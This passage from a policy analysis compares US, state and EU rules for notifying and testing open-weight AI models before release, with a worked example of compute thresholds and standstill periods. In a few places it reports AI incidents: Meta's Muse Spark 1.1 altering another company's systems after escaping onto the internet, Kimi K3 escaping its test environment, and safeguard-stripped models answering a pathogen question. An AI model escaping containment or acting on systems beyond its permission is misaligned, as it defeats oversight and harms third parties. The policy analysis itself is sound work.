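Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the tests more relevant, because the government examines nearly the same model that customers will use, but it leaves less time to change anything. The EU's notice, by contrast, usually arrives too early, before there is a model to test.

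The reported terms do not make clear when a model counts as open. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service for 11 days before posting the weights. An American company that did the same would have a closed model at launch and an open one 11 days later. If the plan to post the weights exempted the model from the start, the government would not be offered a test while a bad result could still change the decision to publish them.

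The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Some attendees complained that the guidance was vague, while others said this was because the framework would change with the technology.

Critics from both parties objected to the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that the government might have good reasons to classify the tests, but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the text of the framework, which was still unpublished on 13 October. That day, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and listed basic unanswered questions,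 including which models it covered.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the June order. CAISI still published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so the pause either did not cover these Chinese models or did not last. Those assessments are valuable because the framework gives the public nothing comparable.

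### Should open models be exempt?

The independent researcher Burak Oktenli defended the exemption in *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that a closed developer controls one model, its safeguards and when customers get access, so officials can test a definite product. Once an open-weight model is released, people create thousands of variants, so a federal test of the original could be out of date within days yet still give users a "misleading government-approved glow".

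This is a good objection to certifying an open model as safe, but a weaker one to measuring what the model can do, because variants usually keep most of the original's abilities. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, the model's general ability fell only slightly. Testing the original would therefore give officials a rough minimum for what an attacker could expect from it, though the test might miss abilities that someone adds later.

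Oktenli would focus government testing on AI systems in use, especially those connected to passwords, web browsers and live networks. A hospital or bank might well submit its system for testing, but the plan does little about deliberate misuse because a criminal who has downloaded the same model would not submit it.

Competition with China is the other main argument. Oktenli fears that mandatory testing would slow American releases, favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and leave the market to Chinese models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* goes further, calling policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest single potential threat to the country's lead. But the August framework was voluntary, so including open models would not have forced any developer to delay a release. The objection holds only if voluntary review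 would become compulsory in practice, and Anthropic's experience in June gave developers some reason to fear that it would.

Supporters also point out that the framework could never have reached the strongest open models, because it depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying it was "never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese models Kimi K3 or Qwen. That explains why officials did not rely on the framework for Chinese models, but it does not justify leaving out Meta, which they could have invited.

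Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued against the exemption in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). He agrees with the industry that banning open models would be a terrible idea. But he thinks the campaign against a ban went too far when it also produced an exemption from safety review, because publishing a model's weights does not make the model any less dangerous.

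His best example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a configuration error during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported terms, version 1.1 could qualify for federal review but version 1.2 could not, even if they behaved the same way. Oktenli is right that the worst incidents that summer involved closed models. MacCarthy answers that Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though without breaking into anyone else's systems.

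MacCarthy then addresses the objection that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. He replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation. But only the developer of a closed model can still cut off an attacker's access, a difference that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stresses. A better reply is that reviewers can remove the safeguards themselves and test the model without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

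MacCarthy also cites Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and got an answer. This shows that the model no longer refused, but without an expert check of the answer, it does not show how much the model would help.

MacCarthy argues that review must eventually be mandatory, with a ban on models that fail. He accepts that copies would survive a ban and compares it to gun laws, which do not have to be perfect to save lives. American law can reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, so a banned model would become as awkward to use as other illegal goods online. That would deter ordinary companies and probably many amateurs. It would do much less to stop a foreign intelligence service or an experienced criminal group with its own hardware, which are the attackers most able to use a powerful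 model for a serious attack.

He hopes to deal with foreign developers by cooperating with China and by making safety tests a condition of access to the American market. On this view, the exemption weakened Washington's bargaining position, because it can hardly ask Beijing to review open models when it does not review its own. The Chinese ministries proposed their own controls on open weights that October without any such exchange, so American pressure was evidently not the only thing that could lead them to act.

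### A safe harbour in return for open releases

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute on 23 October and written by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, offered a different response to China's lead. The leading American laboratories were asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models, without being sued for colluding. Gupta and his co-authors would require any laboratory using the safe harbour to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each version had passed an independent risk evaluation.

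They reason that many developers choose Qwen or DeepSeek because American open releases are occasional and hard to plan around. Low prices also attract developers to open models. Any company with servers can host one, and competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Regular American releases would give customers predictable releases and low prices without making them depend on companies subject to Chinese law.

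The proposal would also work as a notice rule, although its purpose is commercial. Suppose a laboratory commits to publishing a model every October, and evaluators begin testing each one in July. The government would know the developer and the approximate release date months ahead, and the weights would stay private until the tests were complete. If a model failed, the laboratory could try to fix it or withhold it. MacCarthy also wants independent testing before open release but would require it by law, whereas under this proposal companies would accept it in exchange for something they want.

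Its reach would be narrow for the same reason. A laboratory that preferred to keep all its weights private could decline the safe harbour, and a start-up with no need to cooperate with its competitors could publish without any evaluation. Chinese developers would still not be covered. A fixed schedule could also pressure evaluators to pass a model on time, especially if customers had planned around it, so evaluators would need to be free to miss the date.

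## 2024 to December 2026: state laws and federal bills on reports at release

The federal review of June 2026 depended on companies volunteering their models, but state legislatures had already begun to write compulsory rules for releases. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill to make developers answerable for harm done with the models they released. The governor vetoed it, and the legislature later required developers to publish a report instead. New York and the main bill in the House of Representatives borrowed much of California's wording.

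### SB 1047 and the copies nobody controls

SB 1047, a bill written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, developers had to write a safety plan, secure the weights and be able to shut the model down. Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

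The state would have heard about the release only afterwards. A developer would have had 30 days from first making a model available to send the California Attorney General a signed statement on the harms it might cause and how the company had checked its own compliance. The statement might have helped the Attorney General sue the developer, but it would have come too late to help anyone stop the release.

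Developers of open models objected strongly to the shutdown duty. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, so early versions of the bill seemed to rule out publishing the weights of any covered model. In June 2024 Wiener amended the bill so that the duty applied only to copies under the developer's control. The amendment largely met the objection but made the duty nearly irrelevant to open weights, since the copies most likely to cause harm would be on other people's machines. In August Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, still warned that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might shut down.

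The amendments did not resolve a second complaint, that developers also had to take reasonable care that altered copies of their models would not cause critical harm. If a stranger retrained a published model to attack a power grid, the original developer might have had to defend its precautions in court. Supporters replied that reasonable care is an ordinary legal standard that does not require developers to prevent every misuse. A company that had retrained its own model to see how dangerous it could become, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss, would have had a fairly good defence. The defence would have been weaker for a university laboratory that could not afford such tests, although few such laboratories spend $100 million on a training run.

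Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The NTIA had given a similar warning about size two months earlier.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the earlier bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the cost test, the shutdown duty and the ban on risky releases.

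Every developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. The report must give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and publish a framework for managing such risks. A start-up could therefore release a very dangerous model without reporting its catastrophic risks.

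Publishing weights counts as deployment. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and a downloadable file allows all four. Sharing a model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a developer can give the weights to outside testers without first publishing a report.

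The law is less clear about a developer that hosts a model first and posts the weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, whose weights it posted 11 days after the hosted launch. The developer must report at the hosted launch. It must report again only for a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, and it could argue that the posted weights are the same model, unmodified. However, the developer can no longer withdraw the model once it has posted the weights.

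In New York, the RAISE Act as passed by the legislature in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten law drops the ban, applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

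Illinois's legislature passed a third bill, SB 315, shortly before June 2026. By July, the sponsors of the main House bill were listing it with the California and New York laws among the closely related statutes they meant to override.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue |
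| Report on a release | To the Attorney General, up to 30 days after | Public, by the time of release | Public, by the time of release |
| Incident report | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Ban on risky releases | Yes | No | Dropped before it took effect |
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 |

The shared threshold excludes many open-weight models. Heavy reinforcement learning late in training adds to the total compute, but a developer could still build a strong mixture-of-experts model that stays under the threshold and requires no report.

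### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

In Congress, the dispute was at first mostly about whether federal law should replace these state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill to replace them. According to LawAI, a legal research group, he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had moved her to act. On 4 June 2026 they released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

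The draft ran to 269 pages and also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours. In July the sponsors introduced the part on advanced models as a separate bill, as Baeza Garcia describes in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The bill's short title is the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925 and lists five original cosponsors.

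The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and sorts developers above it into three tiers by revenue and AI spending. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports and incident reports |
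| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published risk framework, yearly audit, registration, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The spending test covers some companies that California's revenue test misses, such as a young laboratory that earned $200 million in three years and spent $2 billion. But a developer must meet both conditions to move up a tier, and giving away weights brings in little money. A laboratory funded by investors could spend $5 billion on open-weight models, earn less than $50 million and stay in the lowest tier.

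A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run the scheme. This official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as dangerous, but the bill's definitions don't give the US government that power. The bill's drafters evidently assumed that the threshold would come to cover too many models, which also worried the experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code. Distilled and unusually efficient models create the opposite problem, because they can be dangerous and still fall below the threshold.

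### What a developer would publish, and when

The transparency report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, as in California. Its contents are also much the same, except that the requirement to include risk assessments is not limited to large developers. The report must include each assessment of catastrophic risk made under the developer's framework. Only the two upper tiers must have a framework, so a developer in the lowest tier would probably have no assessments to report.

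A developer may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, but must then send the Under Secretary a complete copy. If the developer publishes the report and the weights together, the Under Secretary might not see the report before the weights are public.

Officials would get the report before the weights are released if the developer first deploys the model under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons. The developer may then delay publishing the report, provided it sends the report to the Under Secretary by the time the confidential deployment begins. If a company gave a model to selected power companies on 1 September and posted the weights on 1 October, the government would have a month to study the report. But the developer decides whether to have a confidential deployment. It could also publish the report on 1 September, which would give everyone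 the same warning.

The bill defines "deploy" almost exactly as California does, so posting weights counts. It also partly closes the gap in SB 53 over models that are hosted before their weights are released. It requires a new report for a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Releasing a model's weights is one of its three examples. A company that copied Moonshot's timing would therefore normally publish one report at the hosted launch and another when it posted the weights.

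The developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether a release requires a new assessment, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for that decision. A sensible criterion would treat every first release of a model's weights as a substantial modification, because users can then retrain the model and remove its filters. Without such a criterion, a developer might conclude that its assessment for the hosted launch was enough.

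The bill is harder to apply to people who alter a model after its release. It counts the computation in the original training run together with any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Under a literal reading, a student who spends an afternoon fine-tuning a published frontier model has made another frontier model, and would have to publish a report or risk a fine. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended this, and a court might well count only the student's own computation. The EU avoids the problem by setting a separate threshold for alterations, at a third of the computation used to train the original model.

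Large developers would also have to register with the Under Secretary before developing or deploying a frontier model. The registration would list the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, and the Under Secretary would publish a list of registered companies. Officials would then know whom to contact at each company. OpenAI lacked such contacts in 2019, when it wanted to discuss unreleased models with other developers. But the registration would not cover what a company is building or when it plans to release it.

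The quarterly summaries might reveal more, because they concern models a company is already using internally, but they cover only the risks of that internal use. A model that could teach amateurs to make a pathogen may be quite safe while only the developer's staff can use it, so an accurate summary might not mention the danger of publishing it.

### Incidents, fines and the word "publicly"

The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if someone's life or safety were in imminent danger. It defines an incident more broadly than California's SB 53 because it includes any theft of a model's weights, not only a theft that leads to death or injury. If the weights of a closed frontier model leaked as LLaMA's did in 2023, the developer would have to tell the government within three days of finding out, and the government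 could warn defenders before anyone had used the model for an attack.

The definition includes the unauthorised "modification" of a frontier model's weights, which produces an odd result when the developer publishes those weights on purpose. Many open-weight licences forbid harmful uses, and some might forbid removing safeguards. A developer that learned someone had removed its model's safeguards in breach of the licence could arguably have to report this within 72 hours. Since people often remove safeguards from popular models soon after release, the Under Secretary would then receive many reports of something officials already expected.

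A late report could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day, because each day counts as a separate violation. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts this with the state laws, which cap penalties at $1 million to $3 million. The penalty for a report published 30 days late could reach $30 million, compared with up to $1 million in California. Even $30 million would be a small expense for the largest companies, but a company gains little by delaying a report it will have to publish anyway.

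The FRONTIER Act changes California's definition of catastrophic risk in a way that could matter more for open models than any deadline. California's SB 53 covers "expert-level" help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons, but covers only help "that is not publicly available". If one open-weight model can already guide an amateur through part of a weapon's design, a developer planning to publish a second model that does the same could argue that this help is now publicly available, so the release adds no catastrophic risk. That reading would bring back the moving baseline that Özcan and colleagues criticised. Another clause in the same definition weakens the argument, because it excludes public information only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model. Unless Congress reconciled the two clauses first, a court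 would have to.

### Emergency orders

The bill would also let the government stop a release, under a procedure described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. If the Commerce Secretary finds in writing that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary may suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding and lasts 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal court in Washington. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day for each violation.

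Such an order could work well while the weights are still private. Suppose a very large developer plans to publish a model on 1 October, and its outside assessors conclude on 12 September that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. They must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order issued on 15 September would last until 30 October, and a final order would then last until 28 January. During those four and a half months, the developer could retrain the model, or the government could help hospitals and power companies prepare.

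This depends on someone warning the Secretary in time, and only developers in the highest tier must have outside assessors. These assessors report at least every six months but choose their own timetable, so they might not examine a new model before its release. The first official information about a model from a developer in either of the lower tiers might be the transparency report that appears with the weights.

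By then an order could do much less. The Secretary could make the developer delete its own download page, close its hosted version and stop work on a successor. But the order binds a frontier developer, and neither hosting someone else's file, as Hugging Face does, nor running a downloaded copy makes someone a frontier developer. The time limits also suit hosted services better than published weights, because a company can repair a service within 90 days and reopen it, while a published model stays just as dangerous until defences improve.

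The bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending" could also cause trouble. A model that helps people make a pathogen may lead to an attack two years after release, or never, so its developer could argue that no attack is impending. The Secretary could reply that the release is impending and would create a lasting risk that no later order could undo. The second reading is better for open weights, because under the first the government could act only once it was too late. But the second reading would let the Secretary call almost any dangerous release imminent, and an order that stops publication might then face the free-speech objections raised against the old encryption licences. The short time limits and the Secretary's burden of proof would help the government answer those objections.

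The summary calls this power the only way any federal official may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department used an export letter for that purpose against Anthropic in June 2026. It would presumably no longer be able to use a letter for that purpose, though it might still send one and give a different reason. Developers would gain a known procedure with deadlines, which Anthropic did not have.

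### Earlier and narrower proposals

A year earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a stricter bill, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. According to the security company ObjectSecurity, a developer could not deploy a covered model without meeting the programme's obligations, and violations would carry penalties of at least $1 million a day. The tests could be classified and would include attacks by expert testers.

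The programme would be a compulsory pre-release review, so it would produce evidence at the right time for open weights. Release would depend on taking part in the tests, not on passing them. But a developer could not post the weights until it had complied, and a slow evaluation would delay release as effectively as a standstill. The programme was also meant to prepare stronger rules. The bill introduced in the U.S. Senate gives the Energy Secretary 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, with options, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seems likely. A developer's worry that one requirement would lead to another therefore has some support in the text.

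PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a more modest House bill from 25 June 2026 that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. This resembles the 2024 plan for coordinated disclosure. If developers had to report a capability when they discovered it, officials could learn of it well before the weights were public, even without the power to stop the release.

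Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would have to tell the department about an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale set in SB 53 from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

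*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the department would have to prove this danger to a court. A few weeks of litigation may be tolerable for a hosted model, because the court can still shut the service down if it rules against the company. For open weights, litigation would be pointless unless a judge blocked the release while the case was pending. Periodic evaluations have a similar weakness, since a company could finish and publish a model between two of them.

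Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. The comparison is fair on the court requirement, because under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary acts first and the developer has to challenge the order. But neither text requires that officials be notified before an open-weight release. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrode state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough".

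### Would the SAFE AI Act require permission to publish?

House members Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Critics say developers would need the government's permission to publish a model.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) makes the bill sound milder than that. Jacobs describes civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy wanted companies to show that they had "done their homework" before their systems were widely used.

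*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the draft goes further. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, even internal. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim et al. use the term "licensing" only for a different bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval for every advanced model before release.

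On this account, the critics are wrong about the form of the SAFE AI Act but partly right about its effect. If officials do nothing after a test, a developer covered by the MONITOR Act has to keep waiting, but one covered by the SAFE AI Act could presumably publish. However, the SAFE AI Act doesn't let a company publish until the evaluators have done their tests, so slow testing could delay a release even if no one refuses it. A firm deadline for the tests would answer much of the criticism. Few large companies would publish weights against the evaluators' advice anyway, since they would know the Secretary could intervene.

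Companies covered by the SAFE AI Act would hardly need to give separate notice of a release, because officials working inside them would know about it beforehand. The officials could also ask the developer's staff to remove the safeguards and retrain the model before the test, which outside testers have seldom done. This approach can't work for an open-weight developer in Hangzhou, or for one whose models fall outside the bill.

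The bill's liability rules might discourage open release more than its tests would. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The developer of a hosted model can watch for such actions and stop them. If the rule also covers downloaded copies, a developer could have to pay for what an agent did on a stranger's computer two years later, under instructions the developer never saw. Critics of SB 1047 made the same complaint about altered copies. A clause that limited liability to models under the developer's control, like Wiener's amendment on shutdown, would remove this burden, but victims of an open-weight model could then sue only its user.

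Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the emergency powers would begin almost at once. Hashim and his co-authors call this delay the bill's biggest problem. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about fourteenfold in that time. During those 18 months, the Secretary could stop a release but would not yet have the embedded evaluators who could identify which releases to stop.

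### Where the bills stand

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor.

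| Text | Government's role before release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Tests the model; no deployment without compliance | Introduced in 2025; sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Can issue emergency orders | Introduced in the House |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Can block dangerous models; sets no binding safety standards | Released without Obernolte as a sponsor |
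| Anthropic's draft | Can ask a court to block a model | Not introduced; under revision |
| SAFE AI Act | Tests the model; can block it | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Must approve the model | Introduced in the Senate |

*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported the senators' request for a vote. The same month, Senate negotiators were working on another draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

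By December the leading federal bills would no longer override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would all leave those laws in force. If one of these bills passed, the developer of an open-weight model would have to meet California, New York and federal requirements on the day of release. The extra work should be modest where the texts share wording, though a state could go further and require notice before release.

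The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which the Democrats will control. Trahan has said she is still talking to Obernolte, but in early December only one of the three leading bills, the SAFE AI Act, had a Republican sponsor. Without waiting for Congress, the White House's SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

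## The design choices, worked through on one release

An invented release makes it easier to compare these rules and bills. Suppose a large American company that also sells in Europe starts training a language model in early 2027. The model has 200 billion parameters, and the company trains it on 100 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

Training lasts 120 days and uses 10²⁴ operations a day. The total passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ on day 10 and California's threshold of 10²⁶ on day 100. The company then spends 120 days testing and adjusting the model. It publishes the weights on day 240 without offering a hosted version first.

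### When officials would first learn of the model

The table treats each bill or draft as if it were in force in its current form.

| Rule | First information due | Warning before release |
|---|---|---|
| US quarterly reports, proposed in 2024 | Three to six months before day 0 | 11 to 14 months |
| EU AI Act | Day 14 | 226 days |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Before staff use the model, perhaps day 120 | About 120 days |
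| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, MONITOR Act | Before day 240 | As long as the tests or approval take |
| June 2026 order, as signed | Day 210, if the company volunteers | Up to 30 days |
| August 2026 framework | Never, because it exempts open models | None |
| Chinese registration, if the company were Chinese | Before day 240 | No minimum |
| Encryption rule of 2000, if it covered weights | Day 240 | None |
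| California and New York laws, FRONTIER Act | Day 240 | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Day 270 | 30 days late |

The European date assumes that the company knows on day 0 that it will pass the threshold. If it found out only on day 10, the notice would be due by day 24. Such surprises should be rare, since developers reserve computing power in advance.

The company would therefore have to notify Brussels 226 days before any American law required it to report the release at home. The FRONTIER Act would not close this gap. It has been before two House committees since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). A large developer's regular summaries of the risks of internal use would not close the gap either. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these summaries to similar duties in the state laws.

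An early date is also less useful than it seems, because the notice on day 14 would contain an estimate of computation but no test results. Those would come in the report on day 240, which would leave no time to act on them. None of the American or European rules in force guarantees that officials will see test results for the finished model before its weights are public.

### What should trigger the duty

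Only a compute threshold works on day 0, when there is nothing to test, but it is easy to avoid. If the company cut its training text from 100 trillion tokens to 83 trillion, training would take 9.96 × 10²⁵ operations, and neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act would apply. The model would probably be only slightly weaker. A rival could distil the finished model into a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens. That would take 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations, below the European threshold too.

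A trigger based on tested ability would cover both of these models if they proved dangerous. The House bill that PYMNTS described in June takes roughly this approach. But reliable results would not exist until about day 120, and a developer that dislikes reporting has a reason to test less thoroughly. The rule therefore needs a fixed set of tests that every developer must run, including tests on a retrained copy.

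A trigger based on revenue or spending exempts universities and start-ups, but a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a poorly funded laboratory releases it. A developer's size is a better basis for deciding how much work it must do than for deciding whether it must give notice. A small laboratory could send a one-page notice and let a government body run the tests.

A legislature could also use two triggers, with the compute threshold requiring a short early notice and a dangerous test result requiring a full one. Some companies would have to file twice, but most would only ever send the short notice.

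### When, and to whom

The company in the example could send a full notice on about day 150, after a month of testing, which would give officials 90 days before the planned release. A notice on day 210 would contain better results but leave only 30 days. A competitor's launch might persuade the company to publish on day 180 instead, which would leave officials 30 days after the earlier notice and would come before the later one was sent. The company should therefore have to report any change in its plans.

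The recipient needs to be able to test a model or quickly send it to someone who can. CAISI has testers, but the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, is better placed to alert power companies. The 2024 plan for coordinated disclosure proposed a single office that receives notices and passes them on, which would be simplest for developers. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and large developers' risk summaries, according to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives. That would help states enforce the law, but dozens more offices could hold sensitive details.

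### What the notice says, and who may read it

A useful full notice would give the planned date and place of publication, the licence, the number of parameters and a contact who can answer questions within a day. It would also report how the model performed after testers removed its safeguards and retrained it. If the company had filtered its training data, the notice would describe the material removed.

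Preparing this would take far longer than preparing an encryption notice did. It would also create a document that a thief could use, months before release, to identify which weights are worth stealing. One answer is to publish only the model's name, size and release date, and to keep the test results confidential until day 240. Officials would then release the results without the details an attacker could use. If the results stayed secret permanently, nobody outside government could find out whether the testers had missed something.

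Some of the FRONTIER Act's rules on these points would suit an advance notice. Developers could not knowingly make misleading statements in their transparency reports, and would have to justify anything they blacked out. Only officials with a specific need could read the incident reports.

### Whether the release must wait

A standstill should last about as long as competent testing takes. Government evaluations of GLM-5.2, Kimi K2 Thinking and K3.1 Pro appeared 22 to 46 days after each model's launch. A 30-day standstill would have been long enough for only one of them. Sixty days would have covered all three and left two weeks to discuss the results of the slowest.

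The standstill's starting date matters even more than its length. A sixty-day standstill that began with the European notice on day 14 would end on day 74, when the model was still in training. The standstill should begin when the testers receive the finished model. If the company handed the model over on day 150, the standstill would end on day 210 and would not delay the release. If it waited until day 200, the standstill would end on day 260 and delay the release by 20 days.

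A company that plans ahead would therefore lose little. The burden would fall on developers that want to publish soon after training, often because they are small and need the attention. Defenders would also have to wait, including security teams that want to run a capable model on their own machines. Open models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so a further 20 days would be noticeable but not large.

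If the office has not responded by the end of the period, the company may publish on day 211 under a standstill but must keep waiting under a licence. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill appears closer to a licence in this respect. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill's ban on deployment without compliance expressly covers open-source release, and that the developer would have to hand over its code, training data and weights on request.

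### What the office may do with a bad result

Suppose the testers find on day 190 that a retrained copy can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The office could ask the company to postpone the release. A request is quick and raises few legal questions, but the company may refuse.

The office could instead require changes, although the obvious ones do not work well for open weights. Users can undo additional refusal training. Removing the dangerous material from the training data would probably mean retraining the model from scratch, which would take another 120 days and cost as much as the original run. The power to require changes is therefore of limited use unless the office can also suspend the release while the company makes them.

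A temporary suspension, such as the FRONTIER Act's emergency order, gives defenders time but doesn't settle what happens when it expires. A permanent refusal is final, but it also loses whatever good the model would have done and is the hardest power to defend in court.

Some proposals would give regulators more power over more dangerous models. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Beijing is moving towards a system that would allow free release of basic models, require a security review for frontier models and restrict the most sensitive to domestic use. Models restricted to domestic use could hardly be offered for public download, since anyone in China could send the file abroad. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) would require open and closed models from any country to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks as a condition of access to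 the American market.

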